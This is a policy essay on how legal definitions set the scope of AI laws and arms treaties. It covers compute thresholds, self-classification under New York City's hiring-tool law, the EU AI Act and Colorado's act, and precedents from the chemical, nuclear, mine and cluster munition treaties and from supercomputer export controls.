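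Regular reviews and deadlines give companies notice and officials a reason to act. But a deadline needs a default that applies if the agency misses it. In 2022, the US Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and left the details to an agency. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The duty to report depended on the agency's final rule, so operators had no such duty in the meantime. Executive Order 14110 avoided that gap by setting provisional thresholds.

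The default also affects who gains from delay. Under SB 1047, a company content with the original threshold would have benefited from any delay by the agency. Legislators could reverse this by making the default stricter over time. For example, a threshold of 10^26 could fall to 5 × 10^25 after two years unless the agency published another figure. Companies that thought the lower figure was wrong would then have a reason to give the agency their evidence early. But an overworked agency might let the threshold fall without anyone judging whether the change was sensible.

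An expiry date puts pressure on the legislature instead. It is most useful when it applies to the power to change the definition, as in the EU, because the existing threshold remains in force if that power lapses, whereas the law may stop applying to anyone if the definition itself expires. Treaty negotiators have a similar interest in making technical changes easier than political ones, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its lists of chemicals.

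Agencies also need money and information. An official who may change a threshold but can't find out how much compute developers use will depend on whatever the companies choose to supply. Arnold and Bernardo therefore recommend that legislators specify the data and expert advice behind each update. If the agency published the evidence, this requirement would help protect it from regulatory capture as well as ignorance.

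### Can an update power empty a law?

An official who can correct a definition can also use that power to remove companies' duties. If the European Commission had multiplied the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk by ten in June 2025, only a handful of models would still have been presumed to pose that risk. The duties would have stayed in the Act, and the change would have attracted less attention than a vote to repeal them.

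Legislatures weaken laws too, so refusing to delegate doesn't remove this danger. New York removed its clause on smaller distilled models before the RAISE Act took effect, and California's legislature dropped independent audits and the Attorney General's power from SB 53. An executive order is even easier to undo, because a later president can revoke it.

Some drafters might respond by allowing changes in only one direction. If an agency could only lower a threshold, it could not exempt more companies, but the law would gradually cover many harmless models as computing became cheaper. The FRONTIER Act would let an official only raise the thresholds, which would protect companies from wider coverage but would not stop the official from raising them until the law covered few or no companies. A better compromise would be to make it harder to exempt models than to add them. For instance, the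 law could require the agency to show through testing that the models it wanted to exempt did not create the risk named in the purpose clause.

Courts can enforce such conditions. In 1983 the US Supreme Court set aside the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, because the agency had not properly explained why it didn't require airbags alone. The administration could change its policy, but it had to justify the change. A court could likewise require adequate reasons from an agency that raised a compute threshold just after the largest developers had complained about it.

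The EU adds a political check, since Parliament or the Council can veto the new threshold. The US Congress can't give one chamber that power, because the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983. Overturning an agency's definition requires both chambers to pass a resolution and the president to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. A president who wanted the law weakened would have little reason to sign a resolution overturning a definition that weakens it.

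None of these checks works well against an official who does nothing. As training becomes more efficient, more dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold of 10^26 each year, and Parliament can't veto a delegated act that the Commission never proposes. Legislators could require the agency to publish a decision by a set date each year, with reasons and evidence, even if it keeps the existing number, so that opponents have a decision to challenge.

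## What happens when companies judge for themselves whether a law covers them?

Keeping a definition up to date achieves little if nobody outside a company can tell whether the company falls under it. Regulators rarely decide which companies a law covers. Usually each company compares the definition with its own products or practices and acts on its own answer, which is called self-classification. A developer near a compute threshold can do this with one calculation, but for an employer that uses software to help choose staff, the answer can depend on how much attention a recruiter paid to a score. New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, is the best-measured example of self-classification.

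### How New York defined a hiring tool

New York City's law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation about a person. It applies only when employers use the output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, and this condition decides most cases. Employers that use such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to compare its results by sex and race. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law doesn't ban any tool, even if its results are very unequal.

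"Substantially assist" is vague, because a recruiter who glances at a score gets some help from it and the statute doesn't specify how much is substantial. The city narrowed the phrase in April 2023, after two earlier drafts. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool's output counts only if the employer:

- relies on it alone;
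- gives it more weight than any other criterion; or
- uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human decisions.

Suppose an employer gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight in a hiring decision, an interview 30 and references 30. The law covers the tool because the score counts for more than any other factor. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, or gives each of them half, the law no longer covers the tool, though the applicant can't see any difference.

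The three-part test looks much more like a fixed definition than the statute does, but only the employer knows the facts it depends on. Many employers probably never write down how much weight they give each factor. A recruiter who reads the score before an interview can sincerely say that the interview mattered more, and an outsider would struggle to disprove it.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

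*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, provides the best count of what employers did. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the findings and emailed the employers, and found two more audits.

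| Employers | Number | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The law also lets employers send notices to applicants by post or email, and the students could not see those because they didn't apply for any jobs.

Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know how many of the 95 per cent of employers for which they found no audit broke the law. An employer might not use a hiring tool, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have hidden the audit deep in its website, or withheld an unflattering one. Some of these explanations involve a breach and others don't, but outsiders can't tell which applies, a situation the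 researchers call "null compliance".

Even the published audits don't prove that the law applied. One employer posted its audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A rule of thumb in US discrimination law compares each group's selection rate with the rate of the group selected most often. If 35 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men advance, the ratio for women is 0.7, and anything below 0.8 can attract an investigation. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, if not most, tools on the market would fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish it. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination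 case can cost far more.

### The state checks the city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. The city had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

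The city took these 32 companies from publications that listed employers with published audits, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, so they were not a random sample. The comparison shows that the city missed faults in documents it had, but gives no information about employers that published nothing.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because applicants seldom know what software an employer uses, and most of the test complaints were misdirected. In one case, the hotline told the caller to complain to the employer. The city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for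 finding violations without relying on complaints.

### Why were there so few audits?

The low count has three plausible explanations: the definition lets employers out, the city doesn't enforce the law, or few employers use such tools.

Employers' replies support the first explanation. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. But some of those 23 may not have used any hiring software, and employers with something to hide were probably less likely to answer. The auditors' interviews support the second explanation, since a loose definition can't explain why employers with covered tools kept their audits private. The interviews don't show how common this was, though, and the Comptroller's findings don't prove that better enforcement would have produced many more audits.

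The possibility that few employers use hiring tools is harder to assess. Workforce Bulletin cites a survey in which nearly one in four organisations used automation or AI in human resources, a category much broader than the tools the law covers. If a quarter of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city used a covered tool, 67 should have published an audit, and the 14 that did make up 21 per cent. If the three-part test instead excluded three-quarters of those 67, only 17 had to publish, and the 14 make up 82 per cent. The 14 published audits are therefore consistent with either widespread noncompliance or fairly good compliance.

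A fourth response to the law was to stop using automated tools for jobs in New York City. At least one employer told the researchers it had done this while still using such tools elsewhere. Its missing audit is evidence that the law changed its behaviour.

The explanations also reinforce one another. A complaint that an employer has not published an audit doesn't establish a violation until someone finds out how the employer uses its software, so the definition makes the law harder to enforce. Weak enforcement in turn makes it safer for employers to read the definition in their own favor. The city could separate the explanations by asking a random sample of employers what software they use and how they weigh its output. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no proactive powers of investigation, but the Comptroller found that the department could enforce the law proactively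 and rarely did.

### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act also relies on self-classification, but a company that claims an exemption has to leave evidence of its decision. An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and school admissions. Under Article 6(3), the provider of a system with a listed use can conclude that it is not high-risk after all, if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. One way to meet this test is to show that the system doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

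- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating a file.

"Narrow" and "preparatory" leave room for argument. Ranking applicants could count as preparatory if a manager makes the final choice. An exception in the Act rules out much of this argument. A listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Software that scores applicants does this, so it is high-risk regardless of how much weight an employer gives the score, a factor that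 can decide whether New York's law applies.

A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system, register the system in an EU database, and give its assessment to a national authority on request. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* adds that authorities can impose penalties for misclassification. As with the presumption of systemic risk for large models, the provider has to justify being exempt. But under Article 6(3), it can act on its own conclusion without anyone's agreement.

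The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed the deadline and released a draft on 19 May (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding. The final version was expected by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (*Draft high-risk guidelines*).

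The delay did less harm than it might have because lawmakers also postponed the duties. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, there will be little evidence of how often or how honestly providers claim the exemption.

The same 2026 amendments nearly removed the duty to register. The Commission had proposed reducing the burden on providers that considered themselves exempt, but in May negotiators for the Council and Parliament "reinstated" the duty. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), reduces the information these providers must enter but does not change the four conditions or the profiling exception. According to its recitals, registration is "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

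The amendments also changed self-classification for AI built into products such as machinery, where a system can be high-risk if it is a safety component. Systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer count as safety components. Because a manufacturer might describe everything as a convenience, lawmakers added that a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. An inspector can check this by examining the product instead of relying on the manufacturer's description of its purpose.

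### Colorado's "substantial factor"

Colorado's legislature faced the same problem as New York in a broader law, which covered decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and other important services. The 2024 act applied to AI systems that made such a decision or were a "substantial factor" in making it. Under the act, a factor was substantial if it was generated by an AI system, assisted in the decision and could change the outcome.

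No company ever had to apply the phrase. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the act's start was moved from February to 30 June 2026 amid heavy criticism from industry. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It drops the requirement that users of AI take steps against algorithmic discrimination. They must mainly tell people about the technology, explain unfavourable decisions and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

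The new law covers technology that companies use to "materially influence" a decision. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin suggests that this test may be easier to meet than "substantial factor", because the output only has to be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor. But the definition in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also requires the output to affect the outcome, whereas under the 2024 act it was enough that it could have. An employer might therefore argue that it would have rejected an applicant anyway. That argument is weaker if the tool scored or ranked the applicant, since the law lists scoring and ranking as ways of affecting an outcome.

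The legislature has let the state's Attorney General clarify "materially influence" with presumptions, examples and objective indicators. The Attorney General could, for example, presume that any score a manager sees before deciding has influenced the decision. But the Attorney General "may" adopt these rules, while the rules on explanations and human review are due by 1 January 2027, so the central term could still be unclear after the law takes effect. The legislature did settle one old dispute by excluding spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. New York's task force never wrote a similar exclusion.

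The three laws treat the same hiring software quite differently:

| Use of the software | New York City | EU, from December 2027 | Colorado, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score counts for 40 per cent, more than anything else | Covered | High-risk, because it profiles people | Covered |
| Its score counts for 30 per cent, less than the interview | Not covered | High-risk, for the same reason | Probably covered |
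| It puts CVs into a standard layout | Not covered | Probably exempt, if the provider documents and registers it | Not covered |

### Making a company's own judgement checkable

A company that decides a law doesn't cover it should have to record its reasons at the time. New York doesn't require this of employers. Colorado requires "deployers" to keep records for three years, but defines a deployer as somebody who uses covered technology. A company that concludes its software has no material influence can therefore argue that it doesn't have to keep the records needed to check that conclusion. The EU requires companies that claim to be exempt to record their reasons, which inspectors need to see.

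A register shows the inspector where to look. Suppose that 100,000 companies sell software, 1,000 of them claim an exemption, and 100 of those claims are wrong. An inspector has time for 50 checks. Choosing from the register, the inspector can expect to find five wrong claims:

50 × (100 ÷ 1,000) = 5

If the inspector chose from all software companies, finding one case would take about 1,000 checks. The register also shows the total number of claims, so the inspector could estimate from the five cases that about a tenth of all claims are wrong, which New York's researchers could not do.

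Providers that admit to having a listed AI system and then claim the exemption appear in the EU's register, but a lender that decides its credit formula is not an AI system, or a software company that decides its product has no listed use, registers nothing. Lawmakers could narrow this gap by requiring a short record from anyone who sells software for a listed use, whatever its technique, although that would burden many harmless products.

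Making coverage the default would also make violations easier to identify. If every employer that buys scoring software for recruitment had to publish an audit or file a reason for not doing so, an employer that did neither would be in breach. Inspectors could establish the breach from a purchase record, without having to work out how much weight a recruiter gave a score. Employers could file their reasons with the regulator alone, so that they would not have to hand evidence to people who might sue them.

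Letting companies judge for themselves whether a law covers them works only if somebody reads their files more carefully than New York City read its employers' audits. Colorado's legislature gave its Department of Law $46,190 for the first year of the new act, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

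## What did earlier arms treaties define, and what did they leave open?

States, like New York's employers, usually decide for themselves whether a legal text covers their conduct, and few treaties give anyone the power to overrule them. The wording of arms treaties therefore matters a good deal, and negotiators have tried most combinations of fixed and open terms.

| Agreement | Fixed in the text | Left open |
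|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Which states count as nuclear powers | "Nuclear weapon" and "manufacture" |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | A ban that depends on purpose | Which agents, and how much of them |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Limits on the missile defences of the time | Defences that use future technology |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | A ban that depends on purpose, and lists for inspectors | Which chemicals states will add to the lists |
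| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | A ban on every nuclear explosion | "Nuclear explosion" |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | "Anti-personnel mine" | Some very sensitive anti-vehicle mines |
| Statute of the International Criminal Court (1998) | That aggression is a crime | What aggression is, until 2010 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Numbers, weights and technical features | Very little |

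### A ban that depends on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its intended use. It counts every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. Under this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, chlorine that a waterworks stores to treat water becomes a chemical weapon if an army puts it in a shell.

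The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. The OPCW (2019) notes in its edition that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so an outdated schedule leaves a gap in the inspections but not in the ban.

In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The poison was not on any of the convention's schedules, but according to Chemistry World the attack still breached the convention, as did the use of chlorine in Syria, which is not on the schedules either. Adding Novichoks to the strictest schedule gave the OPCW the right to monitor them, down to milligram quantities.

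States disagreed about how broad the new entries should be. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, describes two competing proposals. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands wanted to list two whole families of molecules, each with four parts that could vary. Even without some of the possible variants, their descriptions covered about 300 billion structures:

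880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10^11

Russia objected that some of these might be only slightly toxic. Its own proposal covered seven molecules from the same two families. It also included other groups, but the OPCW's secretariat found that one of them did not meet the criteria for listing. After Russia dropped that group, the member states adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW (2020), almost 20 months after the first proposal.

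About ten weeks later, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok. The agent combined features of two of the new entries but matched neither, so it was unlisted even though the amendment covered billions of molecules. The general purpose criterion still applied to it. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, but understands why officials want a list. A chemist can tell whether a molecule belongs to a listed family, while a customs officer usually can't, and neither can tell what its owner intends to do with it.

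The definition did not lead to accountability for the attack. Britain and 44 other states formally questioned Russia, which replied with lengthy documents that did not address their questions. By 2022 no state had gone further and demanded an inspection.

The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar definition without the lists. It bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, whatever their origin or method of production. The convention opened for signature in 1972, the year scientists published the first experiment joining DNA from different organisms, and its wording covers genetically engineered germs without amendment. But it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for about two decades after signing it.

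When member states tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, Russia asked for definitions of basic terms and for threshold quantities of particular agents. Western governments feared that such thresholds would narrow the ban, because a state could claim that any smaller amount was legal. The talks collapsed over a separate objection in 2001, when the United States rejected the whole draft, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

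The chemical and biological weapons conventions are the best evidence in this group for combining an open ban with a fixed list. Their central definitions are much alike, and both have continued to apply as science has advanced. The chemical convention's lists gave inspectors something definite to count, and the inspectors verified the destruction of every stockpile members declared. The biological convention has no such list, but it also has no agency or budget for inspections, so a list alone would have changed little.

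### Nuclear weapons and nuclear explosions

The Non-Proliferation Treaty uses a date to define its most important category. A "nuclear-weapon State" is one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, and no other state can. India exploded a device in 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons, which it has refused to do. A fixed date suits a category that drafters never want to grow, but it also makes the inequality between those five states and all others permanent. That is India's main complaint.

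The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define "nuclear weapon". A 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone had defined the term, and required a weapon to have features suited to warlike use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not need this test because it also bans "other nuclear explosive devices". India called its 1974 explosion peaceful, but if India had been a member, that label would have made no difference under the treaty's wording.

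The treaty also leaves "manufacture" undefined, which has caused more trouble. A government can enrich uranium, test detonators and study warhead designs, and still say that it has manufactured nothing. In 1968 William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, told the Senate that evidence of a weapons purpose would tend to show a breach. This reading resembles the general purpose criterion, but it is one government's explanation and not part of the treaty.

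The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define "explosion". Hansard (1999) records a British minister confirming this to Parliament. A Hiroshima-sized blast clearly counts, but hydronuclear experiments were disputed. In these experiments, conventional explosives compress nuclear material so that it releases a small amount of nuclear energy.

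The nuclear powers wanted different limits, depending on what they could learn from small tests. The United States favoured a general ban, with a separate agreement among the five powers to allow tests equivalent to up to 4 pounds (1.8 kilograms) of explosive, according to the Acronym Institute. China feared that it lacked the technology for such small tests and wanted to ban any test that "releases nuclear energy". By June 1995 the Pentagon was pressing for a limit of 500 tons, as UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations, recounts. That was far more than 4 pounds:

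500,000 kg ÷ 1.8 kg ≈ 280,000

That month India proposed a definition that would have banned any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing or assembling nuclear material. But the draft would have allowed "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which India said it opposed, and prohibited a type of fusion research that India wanted to pursue. The draft also made states responsible for places they did not control. Australian, British and German diplomats publicly derided it. India offered to revise the text and invited its critics to help, but Western delegations did not reply. They preferred a short text that Australia had proposed in March, which contained no definitions and already had majority support.

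Public protest did more than drafting to settle whether a test ban would allow small nuclear explosions. In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, and China tested a bomb four days later. In June France announced up to eight tests. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, two physicists at an American environmental group, argued that a test with a yield of 100 to 200 tons was enough to study fusion and so help develop new weapons. By August, amid worldwide demonstrations, France and the United States had committed to a ban that allowed no nuclear explosions, however small.

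Australia's wording stayed the same throughout. In April Britain had accepted it while insisting that it must not stop the nuclear powers from keeping their weapons safe and reliable, which many took as a reference to hydronuclear experiments. By the autumn governments were coming to read the same words as "zero". Leaving "explosion" undefined let them change their positions without reopening the text, but it also meant that the strict reading depends on what they said outside it.

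The United States still conducts "subcritical" experiments, in which explosives squeeze plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. It held 28 between 1997 and August 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, and maintains that the treaty allows them.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 187 signatories but is not in force, because eight states whose ratification it needs, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until it enters into force, nobody can order a short-notice inspection (Arms Control Association, *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT*, 2026). The lack of inspections matters more at present than the lack of a definition of "explosion", because governments disagree about what happened underground, which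 a definition would not settle. President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). The United States has meanwhile blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to detect "decoupled" tests, in which a large cavity muffles the shock (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026).

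### "Other physical principles"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range missiles. It defined an ABM system as one that counters such missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. It prohibited developing, testing or deploying such systems in space. The negotiators knew that lasers might one day shoot down missiles. In a separate statement, the two governments agreed to discuss specific limits on any systems "based on other physical principles" that appeared.

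In 1983 President Reagan began a programme to develop missile defences, some of them based on lasers in space. Two years later his administration announced that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let it develop and test laser-based systems and restricted only their deployment. It argued that the words "currently consisting of" limited the treaty's definition of a missile defence system to the technology of 1972. It also argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would not have needed a separate statement about lasers if the definition already covered them.

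Critics, including several of the treaty's American negotiators, argued instead that the word "currently" marked the three components as examples, so the definition covered anything that could counter a strategic missile. The separate statement still had a purpose on this reading, because the treaty allowed a few land-based defences and the governments would need to decide whether those could use lasers.

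Senator Sam Nunn studied the secret negotiating record and rejected the Reagan administration's reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1987. Congress then refused to fund tests that depended on that reading, and the Clinton administration formally abandoned it in 1993. The treaty left future technology for the two governments to agree on later, but the trouble came more from its failure to state plainly which rules applied until they did.

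The treaty also did not say how fast or long-range a missile had to be to count as strategic. This mattered because the treaty did not limit defences against shorter-range missiles, but banned giving them the ability to stop strategic ones. In 1997 the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet republics agreed on numbers. They allowed interceptors with a speed of up to 3 kilometres per second, provided that nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. Faster interceptors had to respect the same limits on test targets, but each government would judge for itself whether they complied with the treaty as a whole.

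These limits were much easier to check than "capability", but they came 25 years after the treaty. President Clinton never submitted them to the Senate, where many Republicans opposed the treaty itself, and they never took effect. The United States left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted a national missile defence, which the treaty prohibited under any reading of the disputed words.

### Mines and cluster munitions

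In 1996 an amended UN protocol restricted mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person approached or touched them. Campaigners feared that armies would claim that mines that worked against both people and vehicles were primarily designed for another purpose. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty omitted "primarily" from its definition.

The deletion raised a problem for anti-vehicle mines, many of which have a device that explodes if somebody tries to remove the mine. The drafters added a sentence saying that having such a device does not make a mine meant for vehicles an anti-personnel mine. This specific exception was harder to interpret broadly than the vague word it replaced.

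The United States wanted another exception, for anti-personnel mines that it packaged with anti-tank mines. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. A looser definition might have brought in the world's strongest military power, but it would also have let other armies keep mines of the kind the treaty was meant to abolish. Members still disagree about whether the treaty covers anti-vehicle mines so sensitive that a person can set them off by accident, because some judge a mine by its designer's intention and others by what it does.

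Negotiations on cluster munitions began without specifying which ones the treaty would cover. These weapons scatter smaller bombs, or submunitions, over a wide area, and many fail to explode on landing but go off later when a farmer or a child finds them. In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo promised a treaty by the end of 2008 against cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The draft for the final talks in Dublin left a blank for possible exclusions, so a government that wanted to keep a weapon had to argue for excluding it.

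They filled the blank in May 2008, 15 months after Oslo. Under Article 2, a munition with explosive submunitions escapes the ban on these grounds only if it meets all five conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten submunitions;
- each weighs more than 4 kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

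Before the talks, Britain had maintained that a helicopter rocket with nine bomblets was not a cluster munition. The rocket met the first condition for exemption, which was to have fewer than ten bomblets, but it failed the second because each bomblet weighed much less than the required 4 kilograms. If the drafters had joined the conditions with "or", the rocket would have been legal.

The conditions also left some participants' own weapons outside the ban, such as a German artillery shell with two sensor-guided submunitions. But anyone could see which weapons the numerical limits exempted and ask whether those weapons posed less danger to civilians.

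Both groups of negotiators settled their definitions quickly because most of them already wanted a ban and no single state could block it. Russia, China and the United States joined neither treaty. In talks that require consensus, any of the three could have kept the definition open.

### Agreeing on a crime before defining it

In 1998 the states founding the International Criminal Court wanted it to try leaders who start aggressive wars, but they could not agree on how to define aggression. They named the crime in the court's statute but barred the court from trying anyone for it until they had defined it and settled when the court could act.

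The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, left the crime of aggression undefined, and its member states took until 2010 to agree on a definition. It covers people who control a state's political or military action and plan or carry out an act of aggression. The act must be a "manifest violation" of the UN Charter by its "character, gravity and scale". The definition includes a list of acts, such as invasion and blockade, taken from a 1974 UN resolution, but it is still largely a standard rather than a precise rule.

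Governments found it harder to agree on when the International Criminal Court could prosecute the crime of aggression than on how to define it. A working group had agreed on almost all of the definition by early 2009, more than a year before the final conference. Governments were still divided over whether the court should need the UN Security Council's permission to act, which would have let the council's five permanent members protect themselves and their allies. The compromise excludes the nationals of states outside the court unless the Security Council refers the case. The court gained power over the crime only in July 2018, and it cannot prosecute Russia's leaders for aggression against Ukraine, because Russia is not a member and could veto a referral.

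States kept the subject on their agenda by naming the crime in 1998, and they might never have returned to it otherwise. But nobody could be tried for it in the interim, so governments content with that had no reason to hurry. The court could not try the crime until 20 years after the agreement.

### A number that computers outran

US limits on supercomputer exports show what happens to a fixed number in a rule better than any treaty does, although they were mostly national rules, later coordinated with other exporting countries. They resemble the compute thresholds in AI laws, but they measured a machine's speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), rather than the total work done in training. Most of the dates and values below come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The values from 1996 onward are for a middle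 group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

| Year | Speed above which exports needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000, or 2,000 for military users |
| Early 2000 | 12,300, or 6,500 for military users |
| August 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000 for all users |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |
| 2006 | Replaced by a new measure |

The limit grew almost a thousandfold in ten years, close to doubling every year. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit.

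Officials often raised the limit but took much longer to replace MTOPS as the measure. A study commissioned by the US government had already concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. Buyers could also build a powerful cluster by connecting many small computers that were each below the limit. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, called the controls "ineffective" and found that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts when the limit was 28,000.

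Congress had made MTOPS harder to abandon by using it to set the notification and checking requirements in a defence act passed in 1997. The act also required the president to justify each increase in a report and then observe a waiting period. In January 2001 President Clinton supported ending the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard. He kept them because the statute required it.

The limit was an exact number, but nobody had fixed the test for choosing it, so raising it required judgements that the law did not explain. Presidents justified the increases largely by showing that faster computers had become widely available, and auditors complained that nobody had established which military uses the limit was meant to prevent. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that neither "widely available" nor "controllable" had a legal definition.

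The replacement in April 2006 counted a more relevant type of calculation and gave it a weight that depended on the machine's design. Specialised "vector" computers, which mattered most for national security, had a weight of 0.9, and other machines 0.3. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. Dividing the limit by each weight gives the actual speed at which the control began:

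Vector computers: 0.75 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.83 teraflops

Other computers: 0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 teraflops

The more detailed rule thus controlled specialised machines while freeing equally fast ones made from common chips, which no single speed threshold could do. But when a regulation sets thresholds in several places, one can go out of date without anyone noticing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), which made the change, reports that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" a separate threshold of 500 MTOPS for certain licence applications, set in another section of the regulations, while raising the main limit.

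### Why the precedents are hard to learn from

Like Koremenos's sample of treaties, these examples are almost all agreements that governments concluded, which can make a method of drafting look more successful than it was. Suppose 40 negotiations leave the central term open and ten produce a treaty, while another ten define the term first and five produce a treaty. The negotiations that defined the term succeeded 50 per cent of the time and the open ones 25 per cent. But a historian who reads only the treaties might conclude that openness helps states to agree, because ten of the 15 treaties have an open term.

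Any fair count of what open and fixed terms achieve has to include failed negotiations, both the well-known ones and those that ended too early to leave much of a record. At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932, experts tried to identify "offensive" weapons to prohibit, but delegations tended to classify their own weapons as defensive. UN members have been negotiating a general convention on terrorism since 2000 but have not finished it, partly because they disagree about whether it should cover national liberation movements and the armed forces of states. Neither case proves that a definition was the real obstacle. The 1932 conference also faced Germany's demand for equal arms, and Hitler withdrew Germany from it in 1933.

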